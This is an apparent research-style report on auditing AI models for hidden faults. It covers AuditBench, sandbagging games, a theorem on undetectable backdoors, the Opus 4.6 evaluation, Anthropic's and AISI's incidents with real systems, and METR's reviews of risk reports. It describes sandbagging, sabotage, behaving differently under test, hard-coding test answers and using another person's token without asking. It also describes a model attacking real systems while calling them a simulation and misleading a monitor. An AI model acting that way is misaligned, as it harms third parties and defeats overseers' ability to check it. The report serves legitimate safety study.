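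With only a chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised that to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text outside the usual conversation format. Some tools lowered the success rate. One that pushed the target's internal activity towards "honesty" cut it to 22.3%, because the target produced false admissions of faults and the agent wasted time on them.

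Success varied even more with the target model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The groups differed in how the models had learned the behaviour and how thoroughly they had been trained not to admit to it. An auditor who had practised only on the easiest group would badly overestimate their own skill. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, which compares a suspect model with a reference model, reports the same split, with large gains on models trained on written descriptions of the behaviour and almost none on models trained on example conversations.

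If every miss counted as a pass, the best tool would have a false-pass rate of 42%, and the average tool a rate of about 78% on the hardest models. In the hypothetical population used earlier, where one system in ten is unsafe, a system that passed would have a 4.7% chance of being unsafe at the first rate and an 8.3% chance at the second, compared with 10% without an audit. These figures overstate the agent's ability in one way, because it knew that every target had something to find and it had ten guesses. They may also understate what auditors can do today, because much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 could now serve as the agent.

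Later work has improved the scores only modestly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an add-on that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour, and an agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of the same benchmark. They report 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the lead may be very small. The add-on also revealed 16 of 52 planted habits in a model that had learned to exploit its scoring system, but it never got the model to state the objective behind them.

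Shenoy and colleagues applied the add-on to Cedar and Oak. It led the two models to report some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for similar models without sandbagging. At those rates, a single answer is weak evidence, but over many answers both models stood out from every model in the comparison that was not sandbagging. No method in the original game had reliably achieved this. The reports did not describe what Cedar and Oak were actually doing. An auditor would also need to train the add-on using many variants of the same base model, which an outsider can do only if the developer cooperates or the model is public.

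*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller models released with the benchmark and found that only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. The new method exposed all seven. An auditor's "miss" in a game may therefore sometimes reflect a fault that was barely present. This does not overturn the main AuditBench results, which come from larger models whose behaviour Sheshadri and colleagues had measured themselves.

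### When the model is not hiding

Auditors do much better against models that do not try to hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's procedure for auditing new models. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting files or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of each model's behaviour in test situations. A human auditor had two hours to review the results and identified all five models correctly.

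The agent alone would have caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded the other two clearly committing sabotage and even stating their intention explicitly, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged this. But the agent lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of average scores. The human auditor found it by opening the transcripts with the most worrying scores. Someone who read only the summary would have been falsely assured about two saboteurs.

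Part of the difficulty was artificial, because the harmless models in the game behaved more erratically than the models Anthropic releases. Compared with a released model, the saboteurs' average scores would have stood out. An outsider might also have found the task harder than Anthropic's staff did, because the saboteurs misbehaved mainly on the company's internal work, which an outsider would have trouble imitating without knowing what it looks like.

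### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and other researchers from universities and Apollo Research argue that evaluators with only black-box access cannot do a rigorous job. They contrast it with white-box access, which lets an auditor examine a model's weights and internal activity and train it further, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's training data, documents, code and internal test results. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading models had been given only black-box access and limited documentation.

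Their main argument is that a model has too many possible inputs to try them all, so without further assumptions no number of black-box tests can rule out a failure. White-box evidence might do more. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. A thousand fair answers would be reassuring, but it would be more reassuring to find that nothing in the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, because then the model could not treat them differently.

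*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives the argument a mathematical form. Suppose that a model misbehaves only in a rare kind of situation, which makes up a fraction ε of the evaluator's tests, and that the evaluator runs *m* independent tests. The chance that none of them triggers the behaviour is

(1 − ε)^*m*.

If one test in 10,000 would trigger the hidden behaviour and the evaluator runs 1,000 tests, the chance that none of them triggers it is about 90%. After 30,000 tests, that chance falls to about 5%. The paper proves that black-box testing remains unreliable as long as *m* × ε, the expected number of triggering tests, stays around one or below, even if the evaluator chooses each test based on earlier answers. Probing a model's internals can overcome this limit. The result depends on the trigger being rare in the tests, so an evaluator who can guess the right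 situation is much better off than one who samples blindly.

The games support the claim that black-box access is insufficient, but they don't show that looking inside a model is the remedy. In the sandbagging game, black-box methods cleared Cedar and flagged harmless models as suspect, while probe results pointed towards the correct answer. But on AuditBench, the three best tools in the original study were all black-box. White-box tools helped on the easiest targets, raising average success on one group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the agent slightly worse on models that had learned more thoroughly not to confess. None of the white-box tools helped expose the model that favoured Anthropic's staff. A black-box tool that had the model write the user's side of a conversation exposed it in 29 of 32 runs, because the imagined users kept mentioning that they worked at Anthropic.

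An auditor can also miss the significance of a clue that its tool has found. One AuditBench target faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A white-box tool highlighted internal features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles despite this strong hint. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier research, that probes vary from model to model and struggle to recognise kinds of deception they haven't learned.

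Two forms of access helped auditors most clearly: permission to train the model, which exposed Cedar, and access to the training data, which earlier auditors had used to uncover a hidden motivation. Casper and colleagues asked for both, so their conclusion still holds, though the games give less support to their hopes for interpretability. "Black-box" also covers a wide range of access. The best AuditBench tools did not need the weights, but they did need control over the exact text the model received, which an ordinary chat window does not offer. An audit report that says only "black-box access" omits a detail that raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

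*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues from the other side that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Queries produce concrete evidence about the system itself, while documents describe what its developer intended. Queries also carry less risk of leaking the developer's secrets. The two positions are compatible, since an audit that relied mainly on queries missed Cedar, but one without any queries would have missed the saboteurs at Anthropic.

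Casper and colleagues shared the worry that a poor audit can be worse than none, and the sandbagging game gives a concrete example. Two models in five were sandbaggers, and the only model the blue team recommended after phase one was a sandbagger.

### The theorem on undetectable backdoors

White-box access also has limits, and there is a mathematical proof of this for one kind of hidden fault, the backdoor. A backdoor is a secret mechanism that lets whoever planted it control a model's output. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the contractor can change a few insignificant digits in any application so that the model approves it, and can sell this service to applicants.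 The bank tests the model on a small set of held-back data and finds nothing wrong.

The formal definition compares two classifiers that answer +1 or −1. Honest training produces a classifier *h*. The dishonest trainer produces a classifier *h*′ and a key. For any input *x*, the holder of the key can quickly compute a very similar input *x*′ for which *h*′ gives the opposite answer:

*h*′(*x*′) = −*h*′(*x*).

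The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish *h*′ from *h*. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem. An auditor with unlimited computing power, which no real auditor has, might still tell the two apart.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove one result for auditors with black-box access and another for auditors with white-box access. The black-box result applies to every method of training a classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography requires the same assumption. If such functions exist, someone can plant a backdoor so that no efficient auditor who queries the model will find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. An auditor who could read the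 model's code might still notice the added mechanism.

The white-box theorem closes that gap, but only for a much narrower class of models. Even an auditor who receives the complete network, with all its weights and training data, cannot tell whether it has a backdoor. The proof covers "random Fourier features", a technique for training small networks in which the first layer's weights are random and stay fixed. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The paper also proves a similar result for another simple type of network under a different hardness assumption. It calls this work a proof of concept, which does not cover large language models, and leaves open whether it extends to other popular training methods.

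The theorems state that a clever adversary can build an undetectable fault. The proofs rely on that adversary choosing parts of the model so that only the holder of the key can exploit the fault. Ordinary training has no such adversary, so the theorems also do not show that a disposition which arises naturally in training is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues distinguish their backdoors from the weaknesses that classifiers develop on their own, which anyone who finds them can exploit and which usually take a larger change to the input to trigger.

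Another difference between natural dispositions and backdoors should help auditors. A natural disposition can do harm only if it responds to situations that actually occur, such as a long unsupervised task or a chance to cover up a mistake. An auditor may fail to think of the situation or be unable to reproduce it convincingly, but does not need a cryptographic secret to trigger the disposition. This is only a reason for hope, since a disposition could be very hard to find for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

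The theorems matter most where the auditor cannot trust whoever trained the model, whether that is the developer, a supplier or a rogue employee. Even a highly skilled auditor could not then rule out a backdoor by testing alone, and an accreditor could not fairly demand it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead, including the source of its random numbers, or adding random noise to inputs so that tiny changes lose their effect. Further training may not remove a backdoor, because they prove that someone can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but does not change under the standard training method. An auditor who tried to train such a network would presumably notice that it was not changing.

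### How far planted faults stand for real ones

The experiments are useful to an auditor only if planted faults resemble the ones that arise by accident. There is good evidence that many planted faults are easier to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that had each learned one narrow thing. The researchers compared each model's internal activity with that of its original version and could often tell what it had learned, even when it was processing unrelated text. They concluded that these signals are artificially strong, because real training mixes many goals and much more varied data. They advise people who build test models to mix as much unrelated material as they can into the training data.

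Training may also remove sandbagging more easily when researchers have planted it than when a model has its own reason to underperform. Cedar and Oak had no such reason. A model that did might notice it was being trained, perform well during training and sandbag again later. The overt saboteurs at Anthropic had not learned to recognise an audit either, though some released models show signs that they can.

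Other differences make the planted models harder to catch. Oak and Cedar had learned directly when to underperform, so they did not need to reason about it in writing, and an auditor who read their reasoning would find no plan. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could see it. Taylor and colleagues believe that current models probably could not sandbag undetectably without specific training, though they give no strong assurance of this. The red team could also prepare its models against the black-box methods it expected the blue team to use, which would not happen with a model that came to sandbag by accident.

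So neither the success rates nor the failure rates in these experiments should be applied directly to real audits. A tool that fails on crude planted faults will probably fail on subtler natural ones, but one that fails only against a determined red team may still be adequate for detecting accidental faults, though not sabotage. Success is harder to interpret, because the tool may be detecting traces left by planting the fault rather than the fault itself.

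Researchers who build these games reply that planted faults are the only ones with a known answer. When an auditor passes a released model and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been safe, or the dangerous situation may not have come up yet, so no one can compute a false-pass rate from such cases.

An accreditor could test evaluators on models with planted faults, much as it checks a laboratory's thermometer against a reference instrument. To show with 95% confidence that its false-pass rate is below 20%, an evaluator would have to catch 14 planted faults out of 14. For a rate below 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. The test would also need harmless models, or an evaluator could pass by flagging everything. The accreditor would have to keep its test models secret and replace them often. Anyone can download the AuditBench models and practise on them, and a good score on familiar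 faults would not show that an evaluator can find unfamiliar ones.

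## Claude Opus 4.6: an outside evaluator that gave no formal assessment

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026. Apollo Research had tested early versions of the model but declined to give a formal assessment. Unlike the evaluators in the auditing games, who were looking for planted faults, Apollo was testing an ordinary commercial model. Its main difficulty was the model's repeated remarks that it might be in a test.

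### What Apollo did and why it stopped

Apollo's task was to test for alignment risk, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Apollo received one checkpoint (a saved copy of an unfinished model) on 24 January and another on 26 January. Anthropic issued its first corrections to the published card on 6 February, so Apollo had less than two weeks with the model before its release.

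In preliminary testing, Apollo found no instances of "egregious misalignment" but observed "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness", meaning that the model often wrote that it might be in a test. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. In a summary it co-wrote with Anthropic, it said its testing "should not provide evidence for or against the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6".

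That may be slightly overstated. A badly misaligned model might have given itself away even while it suspected a test, so a few days of testing that found no misalignment could be some evidence of alignment. But Apollo could not say how strong that evidence was, and readers would probably have overestimated it.

### Why a clean result loses force

A model that recognises a test may behave well because it always does or because it is being tested, so its good behaviour reveals little about how it behaves elsewhere. The evaluator can at least set aside the transcripts in which the model mentions its suspicion and see whether the others look different, but cannot identify those in which the model recognises the test without saying so.

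Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured both kinds of awareness. It had access to an early version of Opus 4.6 for three working days and tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company. It found no sabotage. Anthropic published AISI's awareness figures, with two older Claude models for comparison.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
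| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Recognises a single test conversation, when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Picks out the test from two conversations, when asked | 62% | 72% | 80% |

The bottom two rows show that the model had become better at recognising tests and mentioned them less. The top row alone would suggest that evaluation awareness had fallen by about four-fifths. But guessing would give 50% in the bottom row, and the middle row is less informative without the rate at which the model mistakes real conversations for tests. A model may also recognise a test when asked, even if it hadn't thought about it beforehand.

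AISI's 2.3% rate seems to conflict with the high levels Apollo saw. The two evaluators used different tests, and perhaps different checkpoints, and some tests are easier to recognise than others. A low rate in one set of tests therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in another.

Anthropic also looked inside the model for signs that it knew it was being tested but didn't say so. It used an "activation oracle", a version of the model trained to describe internal activity in English, on a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail. The oracle's descriptions suggested very high rates of unspoken awareness. The standard was lenient, since one suggestive description among 50 sampled points was enough to count as awareness, and Anthropic had chosen one of its less realistic scenarios. But the result agrees with AISI's finding that the model recognises more tests than it mentions.

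The effect on a pass can be large. Suppose that an unsafe model recognises the audit and behaves well with probability *r*, and that the audit misses a share *m* of the unsafe models that do not recognise it. The false-pass rate is then

*r* + (1 − *r*) × *m*.

In the hypothetical population used earlier, where one system in ten is unsafe, an audit that missed 20% of unsafe systems left a 2.3% chance that a passing system was unsafe. If unsafe systems also recognised the audit 45.5% of the time and always behaved well when they did, 56% of them would pass, and the risk after a pass would rise to 6.2%. If they recognised every audit, they would all pass and the risk would be 10.5%. This is slightly higher than the 10% risk with no audit, because the audit would fail only safe systems.

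That calculation assumes the worst about what a model does once it recognises a test. To find out what Opus 4.6 does, Anthropic recorded the model's internal activity on pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other an ordinary situation. The researchers used the difference between the recordings to identify a pattern associated with testing, then suppressed it while the model worked.

Suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misbehaviour in Anthropic's automated audit, mostly in the form of helping people with harmful requests. The rate rose above that of Opus 4.5 but stayed below that of Sonnet 4.5. Misbehaviour stayed close to zero in three staged scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

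Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness made the model look modestly better than it would in real use. It also suggested a more innocent explanation, that wondering about a test is part of how the model spots misuse and would also happen with real users. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not show which was right. In the blackmail scenario, suppression almost eliminated spoken awareness, but unspoken awareness remained fairly high, so the model often still seemed to know it was in a test when it showed a near-zero blackmail rate.

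### A disclaimer of opinion

Accountants call what Apollo did a "disclaimer of opinion", a formal statement that they are unable to give an opinion on a company's accounts. An accountant auditing a company normally gives an opinion, which may be favourable, favourable with exceptions, or adverse. They issue a disclaimer instead if they cannot get enough evidence and the gaps could affect the accounts as a whole. A typical reason is that the company has lost its records.

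A disclaimer of this kind replaces the opinion that lenders and regulators expect, so they can hardly miss it, and it can cause the company serious trouble. Apollo's statement is one paragraph on page 119 of a card more than 200 pages long, and it did not delay the release. American auditing rules also forbid an accountant who disclaims an opinion from adding favourable opinions on individual items, because these might overshadow the disclaimer. Apollo did include a favourable observation, that it had found nothing egregious, and then had to tell readers to give it no weight.

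The remedies also differ. A company can often reconstruct its records, but more documents would not have solved Apollo's problem. Apollo would have needed to develop experiments that are still informative when a model suspects it is being tested. Issuing a pass anyway would have been a failure of conduct, because Apollo knew its evidence was inadequate. Because it declined to give a formal assessment, the weakness in its methods did not lead to false assurance.

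An accreditor could make this sort of honesty more common by requiring evaluators to publish their disclaimers prominently and penalising those who issue a pass on evidence they know to be worthless. An evaluator under pressure from a client could then cite these rules. But the accreditor could not supply the missing experiments, and it would discourage such honesty if it judged evaluators by how many assessments they completed.

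### The pass that Anthropic did not claim

Anthropic could have truthfully written that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found no instances of egregious misalignment. A reader would have thought the model had passed, because that sentence leaves out that the testing was preliminary, that the model suspected it was being tested, and that Apollo had refused to draw a conclusion.

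Anthropic wrote that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results" and printed Apollo's explanation. It listed third-party assessments of the model's behaviour by AISI and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in a simulated vending-machine business. It correctly left out Apollo, which had made no assessment.

Readers who skim could still get the wrong idea. The table of contents lists "External testing from Apollo Research" alongside the work of the other two, so they would count three outside tests. The abstract calls Opus 4.6 "a well-aligned model" and does not mention Apollo. Anthropic concluded overall that the model was "as robustly aligned as any frontier model" released so far on most but not all dimensions.

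Anthropic made more use of AISI's result, writing that it largely corroborated Anthropic's own analysis. AISI had faced much the same obstacle as Apollo, but it reported its findings with a list of limitations. It warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident it wouldn't be caught, and that evaluation awareness complicated the results. Apollo's decision to give no formal assessment and AISI's decision to report with caveats were both honest, but a developer can more easily present AISI's kind of report as an endorsement.

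AISI's later work shows why the caveats mattered. In April 2026 AISI reported on a test in which models took over work where sabotage was already under way. Opus 4.6 actively continued the sabotage 3% of the time, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview 7% of the time. AISI still found no case of a model starting sabotage unprompted, so the February result stood, but it would have been wrong to conclude from that result that Opus 4.6 does not take part in sabotage.

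### Anthropic's other grounds, and its critics

Anthropic's decision to release the model did not depend on Apollo. Anthropic's own staff had run an automated audit of about 2,400 simulated investigations, reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and examined the model's internal activity. The company also cited its success with the planted saboteurs, which had not learned to recognise an audit. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, later agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible".

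The evidence from real work is the most useful here, because a model fixing a colleague's code has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's staff used versions of Opus 4.6 widely before release, and an automated monitor checked about 10% of the model's actions in their coding tool. The company also reran 9,000 past coding requests from its staff and found no sabotage. Anthropic found faults through these checks but saw no sign of systematic deception. In one case, the model needed to log in to a service, found an access token that it knew belonged to someone else, and used it without asking.

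Critics thought the process was too hurried. They argued that three working days allow for little more than automated tests, and that Anthropic's stated interest in further work with Apollo would mean little if all such work had to fit into a few days. Anthropic itself acknowledged time pressure. It had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated Opus 4.6, and it admitted that a misaligned model could exploit this arrangement, though it did not think Opus 4.6 had done so.

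Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that it was becoming harder to tell an aligned model from one that was merely responding to the test. Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, was less alarmed. He thought evaluators' tests share recognisable wording and components, so a model will naturally detect them and act differently in an artificial setting.

Krier may well be right about the cause, in which case better-designed tests should help. But even if a model recognises a test for an innocent reason, the test is still a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. The complaint about the schedule is also reasonable. Apollo had said only that the further experiments would take time, so Anthropic could have waited for them. Instead, it released the model without them and disclosed the gap, which avoided misleading careful readers but left the question unanswered.

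### Tests that reached real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The models' task was to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet.

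In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems. It happened in January, the month Apollo received its checkpoints, during a kind of test that Anthropic regularly runs before releasing a model. A search of about 141,000 transcripts in July missed it, and staff found it only in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. Anthropic had therefore released Opus 4.6 without knowing about the incident.

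That version almost always treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise. Only 1% of its reasoning passages raised the possibility that the machines belonged to an unrelated third party. It also tried eight times to abandon the task, which is one reason Anthropic considered this incident less worrying than the other three.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, a later and more capable model, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. In July the company had accepted this belief as the explanation for the model's behaviour. By September the company thought that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and regretted making strong claims about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

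Researchers tested the explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and editing what it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the incident when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when researchers removed the reasoning from the transcript. An auditor who relies on a model's own account of its situation could make the same mistake.

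AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a separate incident, in which AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, whereas the access in Anthropic's incidents was accidental. Lagonsin's *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models, and that the most serious case was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

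AISI has kept studying this kind of behaviour. In September it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people install. In October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had pursued one in the July incident.

### From tests to deployment

Apollo was concerned that a model might behave well only because it recognised a test. The incidents show that a model can also mistake the real world for a test and cause real damage. An evaluator therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour in an artificial test, even if the model knew that nothing was at stake, because the model may wrongly believe the same about a real situation.

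The evaluator also cannot take such behaviour at face value. Anthropic built a simulated version of the incidents and ran Mythos 5 through it 150 times. The model took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in each of those runs it correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such an action in 31% and 33% of runs, and only after stating that they were in a simulation. Anthropic could not say how often they would do the same in real use.

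Anthropic's restarts of Mythos 5 can be interpreted in two ways. If the model behaves much the same whether or not its target looks real, then its behaviour in tests is a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere, at least for this kind of task. But the restarts were also artificial, and if the model suspected this, it may not have believed the edited evidence. It did stop when the evidence was unambiguous, so a few signs that a target is real are evidently a poor substitute for a situation that is unmistakably real.

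Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Part of the failure was an ordinary gap in scope, because Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. It has since added one, and a diligent auditor could now be expected to do the same. The wider problem of building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in deployment is harder to fix, and Anthropic calls it an open research problem.

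Better results from newer models do not settle the question either. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to do severe harm when they did. But Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, because the setting was in fact a simulation. Later evidence, from the system card for Mythos 5 to AISI's December 2026 report on monitoring, suggests that evaluators can rely less and less on a model's written reasoning to tell whether it thinks it is being tested.

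## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports: what limited access allows

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and reviews the risk reports in which Anthropic sets out its arguments about the safety of its own models. METR has read several of these reports in fuller versions than the public receives. Unlike Apollo, which gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR has given a verdict each time, usually agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion. How much assurance that agreement provides depends on what Anthropic let METR see and publish. METR had no accreditation, since in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues, who include METR staff, were still calling for a programme to accredit auditors of frontier AI.

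### October 2025: the pilot sabotage report

The first report was about sabotage, in which a model acts on its own against its developer's intentions and contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data, and concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

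METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes about ten weeks of work. METR read the report without redactions, an internal critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm or deny. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model to silently lose an ability relevant to the safety thresholds. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

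One of those answers was that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. Monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but a model penalised in training for what it writes there may learn to leave out its bad intentions without giving them up. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR could obtain this correction without a credential because it was allowed to ask follow-up questions.

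METR could check few of the other answers this way. Interviews with employees who had not seen the company's responses might have exposed a misrepresentation. METR asked for such interviews and had conducted one by publication, noticing no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective computing power had gone into successive models.

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR assessed their scope, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. It found them small, clearly marked and reasonable. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, because its verdict depended on that evidence, and Anthropic added some details. Readers could not see the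 redacted text, but METR, as an outside reviewer, told them what kind of information it was and whether it mattered.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims "instinctually", without writing any reasoning about them. METR also thought Anthropic was too confident that evaluation awareness had not distorted its tests. It gave little weight to Anthropic's success in auditing games, since the planted behaviours had been broad, common and easy to trigger. The published review listed three significant and nine minor issues, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems.

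### March 2026: the sabotage report on Opus 4.6

For its next review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It also saw a draft internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published two documents this time, one on the report it received in February and one on a corrected version from March, and recommended that readers refer to the first. Readers could therefore see what Anthropic had got wrong before an outsider intervened, which had been harder in 2025.

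METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several supporting claims weak. It was most concerned about Anthropic's alignment tests. Evaluation awareness might have weakened their results, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, so they could have missed more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents.

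That is sensible evidence, but it exists only after a release. An evaluator deciding in early February whether to approve the model would not have had it. It also depends on someone noticing when things go wrong. Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had attacked real systems in January. The attack came before public deployment, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote, but it shows that months can pass between an incident and its discovery. In its October 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and to share them with reviewers.

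### May 2026: a conclusion without enough support

The third review concerned a different danger, that a model might automate researchers' work and so speed up dangerous research, including AI research. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field as very low. The report focused on AI research, the field its authors knew best, and treated it as an early proxy for other fields. Because most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

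The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an "L4", an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes this survey for offering no answer lower than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as one who put it at one in a thousand. Even a unanimous result would therefore have been compatible with nearly even odds, yet Anthropic used the survey to support a claim of very low risk.

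METR also doubted that the staff could answer the question well. In earlier experiments on software developers, it had found that people's impressions of how AI affects their work are unreliable. It was especially sceptical that employees who had spent little time with a model could judge the limits of what it might do with better tools.

The survey's wording may have encouraged reassuring answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety policy with stricter requirements, and its opening line described staff's answers as a main input to the decision about that level. The key question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR classed the wording and the small sample as minor problems, and the coarse answers and doubtful judgement as significant ones.

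Five of the 16 respondents had initially chosen something other than "unlikely". Anthropic followed up with them in direct messages and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to suspect strong pressure, but it had read only summaries of the conversations. Following up with these five alone could bias the result even without pressure, because only the worried respondents got a chance to change their minds.

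One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, although it later told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue. It dropped the point from an updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

METR recommended that the survey use neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option for "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. Even with these changes, Anthropic's argument would have had two gaps. First, a model could be dangerous without replacing researchers entirely. If AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans chose the direction, progress could still accelerate enormously. Second, Anthropic had offered no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before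 dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR thought this order was likely but lacked the expertise to investigate it.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. On the evidence in the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had also shared its internal review of the report, some results from monitoring the pace of its research, and examples of the model's mistakes. These reassured METR somewhat, but not enough to persuade it. METR agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because, after months of public use, there were no credible reports of the model automating any dangerous field.

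Anthropic could truthfully have announced that an independent evaluator agreed the risk was very low. Most readers would have taken this to mean that the evaluator found Anthropic's reasoning sound. If METR was right, they would have been correct about the risk from Opus 4.6 but falsely assured that Anthropic could show its next model was safe. METR made this mistake harder to make by rating each claim separately for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement. For the main claim, it rated the reasoning "significant issue(s)", the information "sufficient" and its own agreement "agree".

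METR sent Anthropic its reviews on 27 April, almost three months after the release of Opus 4.6. By then the next model, the more capable Claude Mythos Preview, had already arrived, and the reviews did not apply to it.

### An assessment of METR's own

METR has also investigated risks without starting from a company's argument. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm, for instance by running outside the company's control. In May 2026, METR reported on whether such agents had the means, motive and opportunity to do this.

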